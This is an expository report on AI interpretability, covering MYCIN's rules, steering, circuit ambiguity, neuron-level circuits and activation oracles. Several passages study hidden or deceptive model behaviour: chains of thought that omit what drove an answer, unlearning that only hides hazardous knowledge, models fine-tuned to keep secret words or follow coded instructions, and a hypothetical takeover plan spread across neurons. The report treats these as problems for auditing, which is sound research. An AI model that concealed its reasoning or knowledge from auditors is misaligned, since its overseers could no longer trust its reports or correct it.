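# Turning knowledge inside an AI system into knowledge that outsiders can use

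## What an AI system knows, and who needs to know it

Many artificial intelligence systems learn their skills from data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Such a system can translate, diagnose or play chess well even though nobody, including its developers, can state what it has learned. The research field of interpretability tries to work out what these systems have learned. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) defines interpretability as methods that help people understand why a model produced a given output.

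Much of this work serves developers who want to check or repair their own systems. But most people who deal with an AI system are outsiders who did not build it. They have to predict what it will do, contest its decisions, work with it or build on what it has found. This is harder when the system is an agent, meaning one that chooses a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools and a memory. Outsiders then have to account for all of those actions rather than a single output.

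### How a network holds what it has learned

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which perform long calculations in layers. An input, such as a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies those numbers by coefficients called weights, adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The next layer does the same with the result. A basic layer turns its input x into h = f(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b a list of constants and f the nonlinear function. The list h, which contains the numbers the layer computes for that input, is called the layer's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with the input.

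A training process, rather than an engineer, sets the network's weights. It starts from roughly random values, then repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. OpenAI says that people design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. This is why no document lists what the network knows.

An AI system's knowledge shows up in its representations, the form in which its activations encode information. OpenAI's researchers found an unusually clear example in how a model closes quotations in the programming language Python, where text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. They trained small language models with most weights forced to zero, then pruned one to the smallest part that could still close the quotation correctly. That part first encodes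 single and double marks in separate channels, then converts these into one channel that detects any quotation mark and another that tells the two kinds apart. An attention step, which moves information from one place in a text to another, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. When the researchers kept the rest of the model and deleted only this part's few connections, the model failed at the task.

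Nobody had programmed that procedure, and finding it required a model built for the purpose. In an ordinary network, each neuron (one number in the activation) feeds every neuron in the next layer, and most neurons seem to serve several unrelated functions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's post, describes them as activating in unpredictable patterns that match no human concept. OpenAI concedes that large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in the sparse models, which are far smaller than leading commercial ones.

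Researchers therefore often look for directions instead of single neurons. An activation h of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A concept vector is a direction v in that space that researchers take to stand for one concept. If they are right, the dot product v · h measures how strongly the concept is present in h. But the product can be computed for any direction, whether or not its label is right.

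### What people know and what only the machine knows

Knowledge here means information that helps with a task. A concept is a unit of knowledge that one learner can pass to another and that helps the second learner with the task. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, uses similar definitions. These definitions leave open whether a machine understands anything. We can test whether something is a concept by teaching it to a second learner and checking whether that learner gets better at the task.

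If H is everything people know and M is everything a machine knows, then M∩H is what both know, H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. Schut and colleagues, who build on earlier work by the interpretability researcher Been Kim, looked for knowledge in M−H. In *Beyond interpretability*, her 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Kim had called for a language that would let people learn from AI. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she used the Go program AlphaGo to illustrate the wish to ask a system why it made a particular decision and get an explanation.

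A system can beat people at a task even if M−H is empty. Schut and colleagues list raw computing power as a possible source of superhuman ability, along with new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge and knowledge that people do not yet have. People can learn little from a program that wins only by searching more positions than any human could, because they cannot copy the search.

The overlap is also less certain than it looks. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and conclude that people will need new words for the machines' concepts. A familiar word can hide the difference. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) imagines a language model whose notion of a good response includes flowery language. A user who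 hears that the model rates an answer "good" would take the word to mean something else. As a check, the paper proposes asking the user which new answers the model will rate as good and counting how often the user is right.

In practice, there is no single H either. A specialist and a first-year student know different things, so the same item can be familiar to one outsider and new to another. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, attributes machine-only knowledge to scale, because machines find patterns in more data than people can process. It also identifies a category of knowledge that neither humans nor machines have, which no explanation of an existing system will reveal.

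### One treatment decision, four outsiders

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. The program shows how much it matters what exactly an outsider receives. Its knowledge was stored as about 450 if-then rules, not in a neural network, and the team had worked out those rules with physicians over four years. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8.

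William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words in this rule meant but could not see why it was correct. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that the rule is correct because tetracycline settles in developing bones, through a process called chelation, and blackens the permanent teeth.

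Suppose MYCIN does not recommend tetracycline for a four-year-old. Its recommendation is an answer, and "The patient is under 8" is a correct explanation. Neither helps a physician whose young patient may die of the infection. A physician who knows that the drug can discolour young children's teeth can work out that this is the smaller harm and that she may have to prescribe it after all. Unlike an answer or an explanation, understanding lets her handle a case that nobody has explained to her.

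An auditor asking about the four-year-old may want to predict MYCIN's advice for the next hundred children. She needs the age limit and very little else. The explanation about teeth could even mislead her. She might expect the program to make an exception when a child's life is in danger, but it can't, because the reason for the rule isn't in the rule base.

The child's parents, who want to contest the decision, need to know which recorded fact determined it, in case the date of birth is wrong. They also need to know the purpose of the age limit so that they can argue that it should not apply in their case. Some laws now recognise this kind of need as a right to an explanation. The physician who works with the program has to decide at the bedside whether to follow it this time. She needs to recognise the kind of patient for whom the rule is wrong, and details of bond chemistry would only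 slow her down. A chemist who hopes to use the rule to find a related drug that is safe for children needs to know about the chelation in as much detail as possible, but has no use for the age limit.

### Teaching from MYCIN's rules

Clancey set out to teach medical students from MYCIN's rule base, and the task looked like routine engineering. The rules came from experts, and the program could already print an answer when a user typed "WHY". It also had a good record. In a blinded test reported in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight meningitis specialists compared MYCIN's prescriptions for ten cases with those of nine human prescribers and gave MYCIN's choices an acceptability rating of 65%.

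Clancey's tutoring program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* describes a session in which the student plays a consulting physician, gets a general description of a sick patient and asks for more facts. GUIDON compares the student's questions and hypotheses with MYCIN's and comments on the differences. Clancey's criterion for success was whether students given novel, difficult cases would seek the relevant data and draw appropriate conclusions.

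Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes one exchange as pivotal. A student proposed that the bacterium Neisseria might be causing an infection and cited the patient's age, 34, as evidence. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, although MYCIN had a rule connecting ages 15 to 55 with Neisseria. MYCIN had drawn no conclusion from the rule because it had not yet settled the other conditions, and nothing in the rule marked age as the condition that bore on the organism. A different rule, which links alcoholism in patients over 17 to another bacterium, has an age condition of the same form, but that condition only keeps the program from asking whether a child drinks.

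Clancey then analyzed MYCIN's rules in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a Stanford report of 1982 and a journal article of 1983, of which *Extensions to Rules* is an edited reprint. The program had never contained the justifications for its rules, which he calls support knowledge. Its strategy was mostly implicit. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order in which people had entered them, so that order was often the only true answer to "why did you ask this before that?" The knowledge base also lacked the basic structure of the subject, and Clancey notes that it never stated that E. coli is a bacterium. The WHY command could not supply any of this, because the program translated the question into "which rule uses this fact, and what does that rule conclude about?"

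When the team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or they gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they had plainly not been using them. The experts had not been withholding their reasoning. The steps from drug to bone to teeth are the same for every child, so an experienced physician has no need to go through them.

Clancey considered rewriting the rules in terms of causes but thought this would make for poor diagnosis. Many steps in the course of an infection can only be assumed, not confirmed in the patient, and a student who always reasoned from the causal model would be slow at ordinary cases. Doing a task quickly and understanding it draw on partly different knowledge, and a system can have plenty of the knowledge needed for speed but almost none of what is needed for understanding.

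A full causal account would not have solved the problem for students either, because each cause can itself be explained further. The account for tetracycline soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey instead based each explanation on ideas the student already had. One MYCIN rule went directly from a white blood cell count below 2.5 units to E. coli and two other bacteria. His expanded version adds the steps in between. The low count suggests weakened immunity, which leaves the body open to attack by organisms that normally live in it, such as these three bacteria.

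The paper argues from the rules and from what the program could not explain, and it gives no scores for students. It therefore establishes what the rules left out much more firmly than how much the omission hurt students' learning. Everything in MYCIN had come from people, but those people had not included their reasons for the rules, so the reasons were in H−M. Clancey could ask the people who wrote the rules, and rebuilding the rule base as a new program, NEOMYCIN, took many hours with them. A trained network has no rule authors to ask, and if it holds reasons for what it does, they are somewhere in its weights.

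Clancey later turned against his own premise. In 1975 he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but by 1993 he thought it would have been more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three physicians knew. He also came to distrust the idea of "transfer", in which knowledge passes like goods from expert to program to student. A student needs to learn where a model comes from, where practitioners disagree about it and when it misleads, but the rules contain none of this. He wrote that, given another chance, he would have challenged students to defeat MYCIN with new cases from the clinic and explain why it failed.

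### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the process that produced the decision, and plausible if it sounds right to the person who hears it. "Tetracycline blackens children's teeth" is plausible and medically sound, but it is not a faithful account of what happened inside MYCIN, because the program compared an age with a number. "Rule 535 comes before rule 543" can be a faithful account of why MYCIN asked about alcohol before steroids, but it teaches a student nothing. An explanation can also be useful when it is false about the disease. Medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited that picture, but Clancey still calls it a useful mnemonic. So if a listener is satisfied, or now gets the textbook cases right, that is weak evidence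 that the explanation was faithful.

The distinction is especially important for language models because they can produce a fluent account of almost anything. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The model takes this text as input for what it writes next, so the text can influence the answer. But much of the computation happens in the activations and is never written out, so the text can omit what determined the answer. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that the chains of thought of current reasoning models seemed informative about worrying behaviour such as deception, but said that relying on them entirely was a brittle strategy that may break down over time.

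## Why a few controls and a simple model may not capture how a system decides

A language model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer, so many researchers look inside the network instead. They want to find something like the controls of a car. Most drivers can't explain combustion, but they know what the pedals do and roughly how the car will respond. "Lever-and-model picture" is this report's shorthand for the view that understanding an AI system similarly means knowing a few internal quantities that one can change and having a compact model of what each change does.

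Stated more exactly, the view is that researchers can compute a few quantities z₁, …, zₖ from a network's activations and write down a short formula g, so that the output is close to g(z₁, …, zₖ). The formula also has to survive interference. If someone reaches into the network and sets z₁ to a new value, the output must change as g predicts. Four conditions have to hold for this to work:

- separable parts, so that someone can change z₁ without disturbing the other quantities
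- stable effects, so that the same change does the same thing on new inputs
- one correct decomposition, so that no rival set of quantities with a different formula fits equally well
- a model short enough for a person to use

A car meets these conditions because engineers designed it to. Training only rewards a network for doing its task, so whether a network meets them is an open question.

### Changing a fact without finding it

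Language models complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". To find out where a model stores this fact, researchers often use causal tracing. They run the model on the sentence and record its activations, then run it again with noise in place of "Space Needle", so that it gets the answer wrong. They then put the recorded activations back, one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back "Seattle", they take that layer to hold the fact. Early experiments pointed to layers near the middle of the network, so engineers who wanted to change a fact edited the weights there.

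Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing finds the best layer to edit and found that it doesn't. They could override a fact by editing layers other than the one tracing picked out, and the tracing results did not help predict which layer would work best. They also tried related tasks, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. In one of these tasks, tracing results were somewhat related to success, but which layer they had edited was a far better predictor.

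The design of these networks makes this less surprising. Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, adds its output to a running total that later layers read. So an edit in one layer can outweigh a fact that another layer supplies without removing that fact. Facts are also spread across neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

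This matters most when developers try to make a model forget something dangerous, which is known as unlearning. Unlearning methods lower a model's score on questions about, say, hacking. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that had been trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. An outsider who saw only the lower score would believe the knowledge was gone.

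### How reliably steering works

Steering changes a system's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. In the simplest version, researchers collect texts that show a concept and texts that don't, average the activations for each set, and subtract the second average from the first. This gives a concept vector v. While the model runs, they replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If v represents politeness, a positive α should make the model more polite, and a negative α should make it ruder.

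Steering vectors often work on average, but the average can hide failures on individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven moved the model in the intended direction overall, but the effect varied widely between inputs, and the vectors often pushed individual answers the opposite way. Vectors from different prompt types also tended to point in different directions, though no type clearly outperformed the rest. Researchers can therefore have several different vectors for the same behavior, and a user can't reliably predict from any of them how the model will respond in her own case.

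Part of the problem may be the assumption that a concept lies along a straight line. *The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model that represents the position of a car on a mountain. When the researchers moved the activation in a straight line from one position to another, the model's output became garbled along parts of the line. Some lines crossed the activation for a different position, and the car jumped there. Someone could follow the correct curve instead, but they would first need to know its shape, and the control would no longer be a single number.

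Researchers have tried to find better directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features. Each feature is meant to stand for one thing. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering and detecting concepts, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt steered best. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford site, connects this result to a wider criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

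More recent results are somewhat more favourable to steering. Shone and Dunlap selected single neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, and found that these neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did. This makes steering easier, because it requires no training or labelled examples, but it doesn't make the effects more stable. Even a control that works every time may explain little. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about small sets of neurons with large effects on behaviour, says that its safety experiments show control over whether a model engages with a request but do not fully explain unsafe intent.

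### Two correct circuits for one function

A circuit is a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by switching off everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains. Passing this test does not establish that the circuit shows how the network decides, because another circuit might pass it too.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks so small that they could list every candidate. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are always 0 or 1. One of the simplest is exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1.

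Even a hand-built network with four neurons shows the problem. It outputs 1 whenever u₁ − u₂ + u₃ + u₄ is at least 1.

| a | b | u₁ (at least one) | u₂ (both) | u₃ (only a) | u₄ (only b) | u₁ − u₂ | u₃ + u₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one researcher switches off u₃ and u₄. The network still gives the right output every time, so she concludes that it checks for at least one 1 and then rules out the case of two. Her colleague switches off u₁ and u₂ instead. The network is again right every time, and he concludes that it checks for a alone and for b alone, without ruling anything out.

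Now suppose that a and b are the results of two medical tests, and the program refers a patient to a specialist when exactly one is positive. An auditor who wants to predict referrals can use either account, because both give the same answer for every patient. But the choice of account matters to a patient with two positive results who wants to contest her non-referral. On the first account, the program detected both results and cancelled the referral, so she could challenge the cancelling step, which doesn't exist on the second account.

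The researchers could discover their mistake by switching off u₁ and u₂, the neurons they had kept. If the network relied only on these two, it should fail without them, and it doesn't. But that check won't settle how to interpret a circuit. When u₁ is inactive, both inputs are 0, so the circuit made of u₁ and u₂ can equally well be read as detecting "neither" and "both" and outputting 1 in all other cases.

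In the networks they trained, Méloux and colleagues found that different circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When they instead started with an algorithm and searched for it in the network, they found that several algorithms fitted the same network and that one algorithm fitted in several places. They leave open whether this ambiguity matters, since an explanation that supports prediction and control may be good enough for some purposes.

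These networks are tiny. Larger ones might leave less room for rival explanations, though experience so far doesn't suggest that they do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a popular guide to the field, different teams that mapped the features of the same AI system reported different results.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

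Researchers who start from an algorithm need a standard for deciding whether a network implements it. Many use causal abstraction, which says a network implements an algorithm if someone can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

The usual test swaps values between inputs. For example, it can compare the circuit made of u₁ and u₂ with the algorithm "at least one, but not both". When both inputs are 1, the output is 0. The researcher then replaces u₂ with 0, its value when only a is 1. Under the algorithm, the output should become 1, because "at least one" is still true and "both" is now false. The circuit gives 1 − 0 = 1, so it passes. The network's score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

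In this example, it is obvious which neuron matches which variable. In a real network, researchers have to find a mapping from activations to variables, and the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated that mapping can be. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without such a limit, any network can match any algorithm under assumptions they consider reasonable. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a powerful enough mapping can recover the input from the activation and then calculate whatever the algorithm needs, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the mapping performs.

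An experiment confirmed this with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Untrained models cannot do this, yet with a flexible enough mapping, they scored 100% on the swapping test for an algorithm that solves the task.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, which can do little computing of their own. A good score is then meaningful, but only if the network stores its variables linearly. Goodfire's mountain car suggests that networks don't always do this. If researchers allow more complicated mappings for such cases, they have no principled point at which to stop. Causal abstraction can therefore support an explanation only together with an assumption about how networks store information, which researchers have to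 defend separately.

### How much of a computation a person can follow

Even a correct account is useless to an outsider who can't get through it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed accounts so far. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how internal features influence each other as the model produces a single answer.

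To make such a graph, the researchers first trained a second network to imitate the original's neuron layers using features that are easier to label. For each prompt, they added terms to correct the imitation's errors. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and dropped the small contributions. Finally, they sorted the remaining features into labelled groups by hand and suppressed some groups in the original model to check the labels. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked Dallas to Texas, then linked both Texas and the features for naming a capital to Austin.

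Anthropic reported that its attribution graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The people who built the method made this judgement, on prompts they picked, and the cases they published come from the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only part of the computation. Anthropic also said that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. An agent may write many thousands of words in one task, and predicting its behaviour brings further difficulties.

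The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge of the process. It is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, but the definition fits neural networks well. A model with 8 billion weights uses most of them for each word or word fragment it produces. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 250 years to check the calculation for a single fragment.

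But this does not show that such a model is essentially opaque, because the definition covers only relevant elements. If a few dozen neurons account for a decision and the rest hardly matter, a person may be able to learn everything relevant. How much of the computation matters is an empirical question, and some recent evidence suggests that it is less than researchers used to think.

### The case for single neurons

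OpenAI's researchers had to train a special model to get their small circuit for quotation marks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small circuits in an ordinary one, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and without a sparse autoencoder. They started with grammar. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They gave each neuron a score,

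score = Δv × ∂m/∂v,

where Δv is how much the neuron's activation changes when "parents" becomes "parent", m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, and ∂m/∂v is how strongly m responds to a small change in that neuron. Then they kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all others to their average values.

They judged the result by two numbers. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains when only the circuit works normally, and completeness is the share that remains when only the rest of the model does. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, and about 200 neurons came close to this. Earlier researchers had needed far more, partly because they measured a neuron layer's output after the layer had mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

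"Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than in "faithful explanation". A high faithfulness score shows that a part of the network can reproduce an output. Each of the rival circuits for exclusive or would get a perfect score, but the completeness score would reveal the duplication.

Arora and colleagues then took up Anthropic's question about Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they selected 23 that had particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups that Anthropic had found in a different model, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states, but changing the group for the general idea of a state did not alter its top answer. On most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

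This is good evidence that networks contain meaningful parts, and some of those parts work fairly well as controls. It's weaker evidence that a simple model can capture how a network decides. The 23 neurons are fewer than a tenth of the 257, and people chose them because their descriptions made sense, which would exclude any neuron that represents something people have no word for. Connections make the model much larger, and for the grammar task the researchers needed around 100,000 connections between neurons to get above 80% faithfulness. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

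### Are neural networks already clean?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which disputes an idea he had helped to popularise in 2020. The idea, called superposition, is that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have more concepts than neurons. Cammarata now argues that he and others misread the evidence, and that neurons group related things whose relation researchers had missed.

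The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. The Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

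He calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron branches out from its original role into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, his project could interpret about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main role, about 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and a neuron can have a different role for each.

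The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis and the Qwen3 audit as preliminary. Cammarata also says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The GPT-2 XL figures do concern the same model, and a random sample of 500 gives the 70% a margin of error of about four percentage points. But the standard may have changed along with the tools. Whether a neuron has "one main meaning" depends on how one groups its roles, and a person told that meaning may still be unable to predict when the neuron fires.

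Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the example neurons still seem to him to have unrelated meanings. The two examples above differ in this respect. Someone who knows that a neuron detects V shapes could guess that it will respond to the corner of a pool table, but no one would guess "do it yourself" from knowing that a neuron detects "iy". The neuron's history explains why the two go together, but only after one has seen both.

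In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) have since tested whether descriptions of neurons allow predictions. They had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model and gave the descriptions to a second AI system. In a comparison with random text, that system could use a description to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with guesses based on the descriptions. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo at best. They concede that some neurons have genuinely unrelated roles.

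Support has also come from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the word "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron had left out "John".

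Nanda's more important objection is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but can hardly guarantee that they have the full picture. According to the Hindustan Times, his example is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Researchers could label both neurons correctly and still miss the plan. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons. Most of them surely do nothing interesting, but researchers can't identify the exceptions from a list of what each neuron means on its own.

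Cammarata answers that each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing, so a network should get easier to understand as they explain more of it. Large models should also help, because their neurons have narrower roles that are easier to recognise. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels that idea highly speculative.

The available evidence is mixed. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the part of the model they tested, and the model's average prediction error rose by just 2.9%. This suggests most activations matter little most of the time. It can't rule out that a rare and dangerous behaviour depends on the weak ones, since rare behaviour hardly affects an average. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 models. Within the Gemma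 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, and anyone trying to follow the computation has to deal with that larger number.

### What is left of the lever-and-model picture

Two of the conditions fail in practice, because the effects of steering vary from input to input and accounts of single answers are mostly too long or too incomplete for a person to use. Better tools could fix both problems. Automated descriptions already save researchers a lot of reading, and nobody has shown that the relevant part of a large network's computation must be more than people can learn.

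Researchers cannot meet the demand for one correct decomposition, even in principle, at least as long as they judge explanations only by whether they reproduce behaviour and pass intervention tests. If Cammarata is right, neurons offer a natural choice of parts, and researchers no longer need a complicated mapping that could fit anything. This would solve much of the problem that Sutter and colleagues raise, but rival circuits would remain. In the exclusive-or example, the network supports two accounts of how it decides even though every neuron has one clear meaning.

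Researchers still dispute whether large networks have separable parts. The recent work makes a good case that strong activations of single neurons usually have meanings that people can state. It shows much less about how those neurons act together, and *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers don't yet have a clear idea what makes a set of neurons one circuit. In a convincing test, people would predict, from the descriptions alone, what a model will do when familiar neurons fire in combinations those people haven't seen.

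## Translating a network's internal states into sentences

Even with a good description of every neuron, an outsider would have to combine hundreds of descriptions to learn what a network represents at one moment. Several research groups have tried to translate the whole activation instead. Their newest tools are language models that take in an activation and describe it in sentences. The simplest tool is much older and outputs a single number.

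### Linear probes

A linear probe takes an activation and returns the probability that some property is present. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot has worked out that it is talking to a child. She collects 1,000 conversations, half of them with children, runs the chatbot on each and records its activation h at one layer. She then looks for weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

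comes out close to 1 for the children and close to 0 for everyone else. The chatbot itself doesn't change. If the probe also works on conversations that she held back, the activations contain information about the user's age, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Probes take little compute and, being linear, can't add much to what the network has already computed. But the auditor had to think of testing for children and find labelled examples before she could train her probe. It won't reveal that the chatbot also represents the child as lying about her homework.

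A probe can also pick up something other than its label. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) further trained (fine-tuned) copies of a language model so that each kept one of five words secret. Probes identified each copy's secret word almost without error, even in unrelated conversations. But the probes had trained on examples from the same copies, so they may have learned to recognise the copy rather than the word.

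### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations. An auditor who has one doesn't need a new classifier for every property. Earlier researchers had trained such models for narrow purposes, such as finding out what instructions a chatbot had received. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted one that could handle any question. It works like this:

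1. The auditor runs the model she is investigating, the target, on a text and records its activations v₁, …, v_K at one layer.
2. She writes a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, K placeholder symbols and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. While the oracle processes the prompt, a program adds each activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, just after the second layer.
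4. The oracle writes an answer.

The addition in step 3 is

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ × vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖,

where hᵢ is the oracle's own activation and ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. The target therefore contributes only a direction, which the formula scales to a length that the oracle can handle. Steering uses the same kind of addition.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target, or of the model the target was fine-tuned from, so the two encode information in similar ways. An untrained copy is bad at putting activations into words, so Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. The remaining 64,000 were about a chatbot's instructions, such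 as to talk like a pirate.

In all these tasks, the answer was in or near the text the target had read. The tests were harder because, in most of them, the answer was only in the target's weights, where fine-tuning had put it.

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the target hints at but never says | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations |
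| A hidden instruction that the target received in coded form | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method of reading activations |
| Facts about invented people, given only a name | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained copy |
| The topic of harmful fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 for an existing method |

These results are impressive for a tool with no training on fine-tuned targets, but less so for an auditor who has to act on an answer. The oracle named the wrong word about four times out of five, and it couldn't signal doubt because it hadn't been trained to. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, it also did worse than the best method that needs no access to activations, which is to have the target continue a message that starts with words like "The secret is".

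Some of the failures may come from the target models rather than the oracle. The targets that had learned facts about invented people could state them more than 80% of the time, but scored about 55%, close to guessing, when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions. Their activations may never have held the facts in a stable form. The researchers couldn't settle this with a probe because often only three to five of the invented people shared an attribute, too few examples to train one.

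### When the oracle learns to leave something out

Training an oracle on a suspicious model's own activations can make it worse at auditing that model, although an auditor might reasonably expect the opposite. Bersia and Gaintseva found this with their secret-keeping models, and the effect was clearest for targets that had trained only on the guessing game. An oracle trained on the original model recovered those targets' secret words 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a target with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a target with the same secret.

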